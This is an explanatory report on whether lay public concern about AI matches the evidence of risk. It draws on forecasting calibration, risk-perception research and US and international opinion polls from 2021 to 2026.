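# Is public concern about AI in proportion to the risk? Evidence from people who are not technical experts

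## What would well-calibrated concern about AI look like in a non-expert?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people report when researchers ask them about computer systems that write, recognise faces, give advice or act on someone's behalf. Their worries range from scams, faked videos and lost jobs to catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most respondents are lay people, or non-experts, meaning anyone without professional training in AI, including experts in other fields such as heart surgeons.

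*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the surveys using a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, the oldest from 2014. People in the United States and Britain seemed to lean somewhat towards concern, while people in China and India were often more hopeful. There was very little data from poorer parts of the world.

Surveys like these can measure how worried people are. Judging whether that worry is in proportion to the evidence also requires a standard for how worried they should be, and the most exact standard available comes from forecasting.

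### Calibration and the Brier score

People are well calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. If they give each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. Concern is well calibrated if it is in proportion to the evidence of risk.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with a score that Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a scheme under which a forecaster gains nothing by writing down anything except an honest opinion. For yes-or-no questions the usual modern version, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

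Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the person gave, between 0 and 1; o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; N is the number of questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double.)

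Suppose Maya and Tom each gave odds in January on the same five events for the coming year. The events and their answers are invented.

| Event | Happened? | Maya's forecast | Squared error | Tom's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large local employer cuts staff and names AI as the reason | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| National unemployment passes 8% | No | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
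| A faked video of a candidate spreads before an election | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| An AI fault cuts off a city's power for a day | No | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Parliament passes a law on labelling AI images | No | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.219 | | 0.092 |

Maya came closer than Tom on both of the harms that happened, but she did far worse overall. Squaring the errors makes large misses count heavily, and her 80% on unemployment contributed more to her score than her other four answers together. If unemployment had passed 8%, Maya would have scored 0.099 and Tom 0.212, reversing the ranking. Five questions are far too few to establish who forecasts better. Studies that compare groups of people need many questions, many people, or both.

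Good calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Two of the five events happened, so a person who said 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated. They would have scored 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Such a person knows roughly how often bad things happen but can't tell which ones are more likely. Brier made this point about rain forecasters, who also have to give high probabilities on wet days and low ones on dry days.

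### Concern is not a probability

The formula can't be applied to the statement "I am very concerned about AI", because the statement gives no value for f. Concern combines at least four things: how likely a person thinks a harm is, how bad it would be, how the thought of it feels, and how it ranks among the person's other worries.

A retired teacher who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity, a translator who sees an 80% chance of losing most of her clients to it, and a father who thinks both outcomes are unlikely but loses sleep over them anyway could all tick "very concerned" on a survey. A second translator who agrees with the first on every number might tick "somewhat concerned" because he is more worried about his mother's illness. Their answers don't show which outcomes they expect or how likely they think those outcomes are.

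Dreksler and colleagues similarly distinguish the thinking, feeling and acting parts of an attitude, and warn that none of them translates directly into the others. They add that results depend heavily on how the question is worded and that the meaning of "AI" shifts, so two respondents may be worrying about different technologies. So a rise in the share of people who call themselves very concerned could come from a change in any of the four ingredients. For example, people may think disaster is more likely, or they may have moved AI up the list because another worry went away. Only the belief behind an answer on a concern scale can be correct or incorrect.

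### Strong concern about an unlikely disaster

One common complaint about worried people is that they fret over something they themselves consider improbable. There need be no contradiction in that. Take someone who believes there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

By comparison, a 90% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of 900 deaths. On these numbers, the expected toll of the improbable disaster is nearly nine thousand times as high, so a person who worries more about it is weighing the two risks correctly.

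The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends this as an ordinary rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude ceiling on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might threaten the species. He is responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday and attend to present harms, and he thinks people can attend to both.

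This reasoning can be abused. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are huge, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts have given for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument then depends largely on those experts' estimates.

The result is extremely sensitive to the probability chosen, and nobody has an intuitive feel for probabilities this small. One in a thousand and one in a million are both "very unlikely", yet the expected death toll is 8 million at the first and 8,000 at the second. False alarms also do harm. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on the emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and on the criminal court, which leans the other way because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price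 places AI with the emergency room, which is right if precaution does little harm. But if slowing AI down also delayed a medicine that would have saved a million people, the calculation would have to include those deaths. The arithmetic can therefore show that a person's worry is consistent with the probability they started with, but not that the probability is right.

### Level, ordering, updating, confidence

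Concern can go wrong in four separate ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Public concern about AI can be too high or too low. "Very concerned" can't be checked against a true value, so we have to test the beliefs behind it. A group is poorly calibrated if it gives an average chance of 60% to a long list of AI harms and only a fifth of them occur, or if its members estimate ten times as many victims of AI fraud as any credible count. In a classic study of this kind, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year (about 50,000 at the time) and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from forty other causes. People guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) reports in *The Laws of Fear*. Dramatic deaths come easily to mind,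 and people judge how common something is by how easily they recall it, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic.

One part of calibration is ordering, or which risks worry people most. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its own experts' rankings of risks with the public's. According to Sunstein, the public's five leading health worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts rated none of these high, but they did rate indoor radon and indoor air pollution high, which the public ranked last. Ann Bostrom similarly reports in *Risk Perceptions* that the agency's experts ranked radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 problems, while the public ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest in polls. For AI, the ordering would clearly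 be wrong if people worried more about one harm than about another that is both more likely and at least as bad. If one harm is more likely and the other is worse, judging the order requires multiplying each harm's probability by its severity.

The public could be right about which AI dangers are greater and still misjudge how great they all are. A forecaster made this kind of error in 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, so the forecaster ranked the days sensibly, but it rained on only about half the days with a forecast of 80% or more.

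News should change a person's level of concern only to the extent that it was more likely to appear if the risk is high than if it is low. A story that would have run either way should not change it. Disaster insurance purchases suggest how people fail to update this way. Sunstein notes that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade, though the buyers who drop out have learned nothing reassuring about the risk. The equivalent for AI would be a series of polls in which worry jumps after one vivid incident and falls back without any new facts, or an experiment in which a weak argument persuades readers as much as a strong one. Worry that doesn't change in response to strong evidence is also poorly calibrated.

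The last element is confidence, or how sure people are, which is separate from how worried they are. People who say they are 90% sure should be right nine times in ten, but without training most people are right less often than they claim. The best way to check is to take questions that have since been settled, group a person's answers by how sure they were, and see how often each group was right. Where nothing has been settled, certainty about a matter that divides specialists is still a warning sign. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". This applies to people who dismiss a risk as well, because "it will never happen" is a forecast of zero and needs as much support as a forecast of doom.

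### What to compare concern with when the outcome is unknown

To judge whether people's beliefs are well calibrated, we need something to compare them with, and we don't yet know the outcome for the largest AI risks. There are four substitutes, each with a serious weakness.

Resolved forecasts are the best evidence of calibration, because they can be checked against what happened. Panels such as LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), which puts the same questions about AI to experts, proven forecasters and members of the public, exist partly to produce them. But the questions that resolve have near dates and clear answers, and predicting next year's test scores or sales figures well is only indirect evidence of judgment about a catastrophe decades away. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either. If one person thinks the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%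 and another thinks it is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second. Ten such years would favour the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

Recorded harms, such as counts of frauds, injuries or layoffs attributed to AI, are based on actual events. But they miss harms that victims never notice or report, and they deal poorly with cases where AI was one of several causes. Records drawn from news coverage also tend to overrepresent dramatic events, the same bias that distorted the guesses about tornadoes. And past harms are a poor guide to a technology that is changing fast.

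Expert estimates are another standard, and they cover the future and the catastrophic cases, which the other standards mostly do not. But it is hard to know whether they are any good. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Reason*, a review of Sunstein's book of that name, objects that Sunstein has to show that the experts are right about risk as well as that the public is wrong. The objection is stronger for AI than for radon, where experts could at least measure the gas in people's basements. Someone who knows how to build a language model may be no better than others at predicting what societies will do with it. Price replies that risk management normally relies on imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and that there is no alternative when the decision cannot wait. That is true, but a gap between the public and experts is still only a reason to look further,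 because it does not show which group is wrong.

Checking whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other requires no outside standard. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2050 but a 5% chance that it kills at least a million people by then has made a mistake, because killing most of humanity would also mean killing at least a million people. Thinking a disaster is more likely by 2030 than by 2040 is the same kind of mistake. This check catches confusion, especially about very small numbers, but it can miss estimates that are all too high or all too low, since these may not contradict each other.

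### Which experts should a non-expert believe?

The experts also disagree with one another. According to Price, some major figures in AI research warn of catastrophe and others dismiss the warning. A lay person cannot check the technical work of either side. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a standard philosophical treatment of the problem, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, ratings by qualified judges (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

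Arguments help a novice less than one would hope, because the novice usually cannot assess the premises that matter. But a novice can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while another leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. This evidence is unreliable, since practised debaters can seem well informed when they are not.

Counting heads has a flaw that Goldman demonstrates with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the danger is real. When expert X warns of it, the listener should multiply the odds on H by

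P(X warns | H) / P(X warns | not H)

If X would warn with probability 0.8 were the danger real and 0.4 were it not, the ratio is 2 and the odds double. When Y joins in, the odds change by a second factor:

P(Y warns | X warns and H) / P(Y warns | X warns and not H)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both parts of this fraction are 1, and Y's warning adds nothing. Ten experts with a ratio of 2 apiece would multiply the odds by 1,024 if each reached the view separately, but only by 2 if they were all repeating a single teacher. Goldman shows that Y's warning adds nothing even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, as long as Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

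We can learn little from the number of signatures under an open letter until we know how the signatories formed their views, since people who work in one field tend to read the same papers and listen to the same senior colleagues. But independence is a matter of degree, and an expert who looked for holes in a colleague's reasoning and found none does add weight to the colleague's view. Sunstein describes a similar problem among lay people, which he calls an informational cascade. One person adopts a friend's view of a danger, a third defers to the two of them, and soon a whole circle holds a belief that rests on one person's opinion.

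Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Interests are harder to interpret in AI. Company scientists have an obvious reason to play down danger, but the *Nature* editorial that Price attacks argued that talk of all-powerful machines suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

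Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish that without becoming an astronomer. But novices seldom have track records readily available, and for predictions of AI catastrophe none exist. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic about whether judging the people who make the claims will reliably leave a novice with a better justified belief.

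A non-expert who doesn't know which expert to trust can average their estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. Equal weights give about 5%. Giving the alarmed expert only a one in ten chance of being right still gives about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the calm expert's figure. Unresolved disagreement among credible experts is therefore itself a reason for some concern when the possible harm is very large. It doesn't justify certainty in either direction, and the calculation is useless if the alarmed expert's 10% was a guess.

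### Dread, consent and the limits of counting deaths

So far this report has treated risk as probability multiplied by the number of victims. Slovic's research suggests that ordinary people use the word more broadly. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate long lists of hazards on features such as how new, voluntary and controllable they were. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reduced these ratings to two main dimensions. The first, dread, covers lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Nuclear power scores very high on it. The second, the unknown, covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Lay judgments of risk closely follow the dread dimension, while experts' judgments follow the number of deaths per year.

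The same features explain why people neglect some risks. According to *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports list that Slovic reviewed, people feared West Nile virus because it was new and much discussed. But because particulate air pollution is chronic and few people are aware of it, the list notes, they fear it less than scientists think they should.

Slovic concluded, with good reason, that lay people have a "rival rationality", in some respects richer than the experts' own. A skier who accepts a fair chance of a broken neck but objects to a much smaller risk from a food additive may have judged both risks accurately. The skier chose to ski, enjoys it and has some control over the danger, whereas someone else imposed the additive's risk and profits from it. A decent society cares about consent, control and fairness, which death counts omit. AI has many of the features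 on Slovic's list. It is new, outsiders cannot see how it works, and few of the people it affects had any say in whether to build it. Someone who objects to that can be deeply concerned about AI and still have accurate beliefs about how many people it has hurt.

Sunstein doubts that the research shows as much as Slovic claims. The researchers supplied the scales for consent and fairness; participants did not bring up these concerns themselves. The rankings also fit Slovic's theory badly. Of ninety hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, although smoking is hardly less voluntary than using marijuana. Pesticides ranked seventh, while food irradiation ranked 39th. Sunstein suggests a simpler explanation: people were trying to judge how many lives each hazard takes, and often got it wrong.

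*Fear of Democracy* (2006), by Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil, argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their cultural outlook, and that Sunstein had mistaken this for irrationality. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that culture has this influence because people's reasoning is limited. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, held that experts have cultural outlooks too, and that a democracy must not simply dismiss popular perceptions.

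Sunstein has the stronger argument on the narrow question of calibration. Consent and fairness can justify giving extra weight to a death from an imposed risk, but they don't change how many people the risk kills. Similarly, a cultural outlook may explain why two people believe different death tolls, but both tolls can't be correct. In an analysis of arsenic in drinking water, which Sunstein mentions, the EPA raised the monetary value of the risk by 7% because exposure was involuntary and beyond people's control. One can argue that 7% is much too low, but that is an argument about values and doesn't change the estimate of how many people arsenic kills.

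Worry based on a wrong figure and worry about something the figure omits are hard to tell apart in a survey, because both can produce the same answer. One way to distinguish them is to give people the accurate figure and ask again. If the worry shrinks, some of it probably rested on a wrong figure. If it stays, the person may be weighing something the figure omits or may not believe the figure, and a researcher has to ask which.

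## How has public concern changed since 2021, and how far can the polls be trusted?

In the United States, the share of people who are mainly worried about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly changed since. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asks adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The full record of the question, which Pew Research Center (2026) published separately, has the interview dates:

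| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, meaning that about 95% of such samples would give a result within 1.8 points of the figure for all adults. Comparing two surveys involves the error in both, so if each has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The changes from 52% to 51% to 50% and back to 52% could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 14-point rise is too large for that.

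That rise happened in under eight months, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The timing suggests a link, but a question that Pew asks about once a year can't isolate the cause. The share of people equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by five.

Pew also changed the question after 2021. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Roser points out that the first version opened with a definition of AI programs as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Later versions dropped it. This could have been a serious problem for the series, but the figure moved by only one point when the wording changed, and the jump came later, between two surveys with identical wording. Anyone who distrusts the 2021 figure can start from 2022 and get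 nearly the same result. (A real change and a wording effect might have cancelled out in 2022, though nothing suggests that they did.)

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University have asked a different question since 2023, which is whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In the latest survey, of 3,270 adults in May 2026, 52% chose equal amounts and 9% chose more good. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years before falling from 31% to 27%.

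So between 2023 and 2025 one series was flat and the other fell by nine points.

### Why Pew and Gallup disagree about 2023 to 2025

Nine points is far too many to be sampling error. Most likely, the two questions measure different things. Gallup's is about what AI does on balance, while Pew's is about how people feel when they imagine more of it. This fits Dreksler and colleagues' distinction between the thinking and feeling parts of an attitude. For example, a nurse who began using a chatbot for paperwork in 2024 might well have moved from "more harm" to "equal amounts" and still disliked the idea of AI spreading through her hospital.

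International data show the two parts moving separately. Each year the polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree with statements about products and services that use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University, reproduces the results. The share who said these products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 54% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. The share who said the products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The second series closely resembles Pew's, with a jump of 13 points in the same year followed by a plateau, while the first improved over the same two years as Gallup's. Ipsos has changed its list of countries over time, so some of this movement may come from the list, but the similarity to Pew's and Gallup's results makes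 it unlikely that all of it does.

A three-way question can also miss changes in how strongly people feel, because the results change only when someone switches from one answer to another. Someone who was terrified in 2023 and only uneasy in 2025 would have chosen "more concerned than excited" both times. Pew's figures dip and recover in the same years as Gallup's, but by two points instead of eight or nine, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

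A third series helps to show when opinion turned. In *Support for AI Development* (2026), Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, describes an automated survey that has polled a new group of 11 Americans every day since 18 April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026 it had 8,551 respondents. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 over the first thirty days and 0.46 over the last thirty. A model that allows one change in trend puts the turning point at 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, with support rising by about 0.4 points a year before that date and falling by about 1 point a year after it. Jones calls the analysis speculative, and the daily samples are tiny, but Gallup's series, which used different questions and respondents, also shows an improvement up to 2025 and a reversal in 2026.

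Together, the polls suggest that Americans became more worried in 2023, then came to view AI's practical effects somewhat more favourably without becoming less uneasy, and then lost that goodwill after the spring of 2025. Seeing all three changes requires both Pew's and Gallup's series, because Pew's shows only the first and Gallup's began after it.

### New samples and repeat interviews

Pew, Gallup and Jones all report repeated cross-sections, which give totals for the population at separate times. These can show the net change in concern, but not who changed their minds. For example, if the concerned share rises from 50% to 52%, as few as 2% of people could have changed their minds, or as many as 98% (48% who stopped being concerned and 50% who became concerned).

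A panel study avoids this by interviewing the same people again. (The word "panel" causes confusion, because polling companies also use it for the standing pool of volunteers or recruits from which they draw each sample. Pew's surveys draw on a panel in that second sense, but Pew publishes this trend as a set of snapshots.)

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a panel survey of American adults. The centre interviewed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 from the first round. It asked whether, over the next ten years, "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." would be positive, negative or equal. In the first round, 42% said negative and 17% said positive. In the second, 39% said negative and 18% said positive.

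Comparing the two full samples gives a fall of 2.4 points in the negative share, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +2.4. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer gives a fall of 1.4 points, with an interval from −5.1 to +2.3. The second interval is about a quarter narrower, for a reason that a formula makes plain:

Error of the change = √(e₁² + e₂² − 2r·e₁·e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the standard errors of the two surveys, and r is the correlation between their estimates that comes from interviewing the same people. If each survey uses a new sample, r is zero and the errors accumulate. When the same people are interviewed again, whatever was unusual about the sample in March is still unusual in June, so much of it cancels out from the estimated change.

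Neither interval rules out a real fall of several points, or a small rise. But the survey could detect a large shift. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, and by 12.5 points among people who answered both times. Americans turned sharply against local data centres without becoming detectably more pessimistic about AI, so a headline about a "backlash against AI" could be wrong about attitudes to the technology even if it is right about data centres.

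The repeat interviews also show that individual answers can change a lot while the total stays flat. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to everybody else. Some people must have changed their minds in each direction. Others were probably torn between "equal" and "somewhat negative" and ticked one in March and the other in June. Two interviews are not enough to separate real changes of mind from this noise. Some people also drop out of panels (7% in this case), and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI because they keep being asked about it.

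### What a middle answer does

Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026, choosing only those that picked their respondents at random. The table shows the results of four of them. The fourth one listed is a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that Quinnipiac University conducted in March.

| Survey | Choice | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
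| Pew Research Center | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative or positive impact in ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good | 55% | None | 34% |

Ipsos carried out the fifth poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* among 2,545 adults in October. In it, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser concludes that wording matters but the overall picture is consistent, because negative answers outnumber positive ones in every poll.

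The polls consistently find more negative than positive views of AI, but the gap varies widely. Pew's respondents were nearly six times as likely to be negative as positive, and Quinnipiac's only about one and a half times. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the most useful to compare, because both asked people to weigh harm against good. Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac didn't. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share was 25 points higher. If the two samples were similar, more of the people who would choose the middle answer lean positive than negative. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, and some people give more positive answers to an interviewer than on a web form. Still, anyone quoting Gallup's 9% as the share of Americans who see more good than harm in AI should know that it can nearly quadruple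 when people have to choose.

A middle answer also lumps together people who feel quite differently. "Equally concerned and excited" fits someone who is both thrilled and frightened by AI, but also someone with no strong feelings either way. Ipsos avoids this by asking about excitement and nervousness separately. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that the numbers of excited and nervous people are now almost equal, and that many people are both.

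Roser's title is too strong in any case. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that whether positive or negative views predominated depended on the question. 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. But 49% picked one of the top two levels of risk for society, while 26% picked one of the top two levels of benefit.

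The answer also depends on whom people have in mind and which use of AI they are considering. In the same survey, 49% put the risk to society in the top two levels, compared with 35% for the risk to the average American and 24% for the risk to themselves. Among Annenberg's respondents, 57% were positive about medical research and 16% negative, while 6% were positive about privacy and 69% negative. A question about AI in general leaves each person to decide which of these to think about. Eom and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a long definition that mentioned self-driving cars, music recommendations and machines that can replace humans at many tasks. The definition gave everyone the same starting point, but it also led them to think of those particular examples.

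Wording doesn't always matter so much. In April 2023 YouGov, an online polling company, randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support was 57% with no background, 61% with a sentence about technology leaders who feared "profound risks", and 60% when the question also included the views of the pause's critics.

### Who answers

Pew, Gallup and Annenberg use probability samples, which recruit people at random, mostly by writing to random addresses, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. Roser left out opt-in polls, citing one in which a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a random sample, it got 3%. People who click through a survey as quickly as possible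 will "agree" with almost anything, which can make a rare view look much more common than it is.

People who take online surveys for money are also unusually at ease online, which could affect their answers about AI. In Pew's surveys abroad, constant internet users were less worried about AI than other people in many countries. This would make opt-in samples understate concern. But careless answers could inflate agreement with an alarming statement, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. Weighting by age, sex and education won't remove either effect, and the margin of error doesn't include them.

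Jones recruited respondents through Prolific, an opt-in platform, and paid each person 30 cents for two minutes. Fewer than 5% of them were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Their average support for AI was still slightly positive in May 2026, while Pew's random sample was heavily negative a month later. The gap is probably due partly to the sample and partly to the question, since a person can be worried about a technology and still want it developed. Jones's average is therefore an unreliable estimate of the level of support among Americans. The trend is more believable, because a bias that stays the same from month to month doesn't affect the change between months. The trend would mislead only if the kind of person who uses Prolific had also changed around April 2025.

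### Worry "about the possibility"

The most striking results come from questions about catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

Respondents could reasonably take this question to mean either "Given how likely you think this is, how much does it worry you?" or "How bad would it be if this happened?" Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would answer "not at all" to the first and "very" to the second.

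An earlier poll might have primed people to worry by first mentioning machines overtaking human intelligence and an open letter about AI's risks. YouGov's new poll left out the question about machine intelligence, asked about a pause in AI development only after the extinction question, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was the same 46%, so neither the question order nor the assumption that AI could end humanity was producing the worry.

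But concern in the poll did not consistently follow probability. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, the figure was 66% for nuclear weapons, 53% for a pandemic and 46% for AI. The general risk includes all of these causes, so it must be at least as large as any one of them. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the vaguer statement that contains it. The same result would also follow if many people were judging how terrible each scenario sounded. Concern can also be lower than perceived likelihood, as 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

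Roser infers too much from a September 2026 poll in which 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He takes it to show that most Americans believe the risk exists. They may believe that, but a pollster would have to ask them for a probability to find out.

### Prompted and unprompted worry

A poll question about AI prompts people to think about it when they may not have done so all week. To find out what people worry about unprompted, pollsters need to ask an open-ended question without mentioning AI.

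Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It sorted the answers with a language model and checked them by hand. After weighting, 58% of the lists included climate change, 42% nuclear and similar weapons, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI. When YouGov let Britons choose up to three items from a ready-made list in 2023, 17% chose AI.

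The list's effect may be larger than those figures suggest. People given the list chose about two items on average, while nearly everyone given blank spaces filled in all three. Fewer choices should mean a lower share for each cause, and climate change did fall by about a third, from 58% to 38%, but AI's share nearly doubled. Rethink Priorities guesses that either AI doesn't occur to people as a cause until they see it listed, when they find it plausible, or it does occur to them but they think it would look silly to write down. The second explanation was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, after two more years of public warnings. The comparison is also limited because both samples were opt-in and they were taken a year apart.

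Open-ended questions measure salience, meaning how readily a danger comes to mind, while direct questions measure what people think once they consider it. Neither is a more accurate measure of concern. Most people would never volunteer that they were worried about carbon monoxide, but they would rightly say it was dangerous if asked. Politicians and campaigners who treat a high figure from a direct question as evidence of an urgent public priority are likely to be disappointed.

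By 2026 people were ranking AI above some ordinary political worries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third included the development of AI among their main concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents chose from a list that Public First supplied, so the poll doesn't show how many would have mentioned AI unprompted.

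### Differences between countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI in the countries pollsters have covered. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question from 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and added its American figures from June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited.

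| More concerned than excited | Countries |
|---|---|
| 45–50% | United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece, Canada |
| 35–39% | United Kingdom, Argentina, Spain, Poland, Mexico, France |
| 30–34% | Netherlands, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, Sweden, South Africa |
| 20–29% | Germany, Japan, Turkey, Nigeria, Israel |
| 16–19% | India, South Korea |

Excited people outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea. In South Korea, 16% were mainly concerned, but this understates concern there, because another 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. In India, 19% were mainly concerned, but about a quarter of people gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Among Indians who did answer, about 26% were mainly concerned. A low figure can mean that people have thought about AI and feel fine about it, or that they have not thought about it.

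Brazil's results show most clearly why one question is not enough to rank countries. In Pew's survey, Brazil was the fourth most concerned of 25 countries. Zhang and Johnson list it as the fourth most positive of 15, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India, in Public First's 2026 poll, which asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Brazilians may expect AI to do their country good and still be nervous about it, like the Ipsos respondents who were both excited and nervous. Differences between the two samples could also be part of the reason. The United States and Canada, by contrast, ranked near the negative end of both polls.

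Attitudes are changing in the hopeful countries too. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness in India rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year rise of any country in the Ipsos survey. Excitement there rose by only two points.

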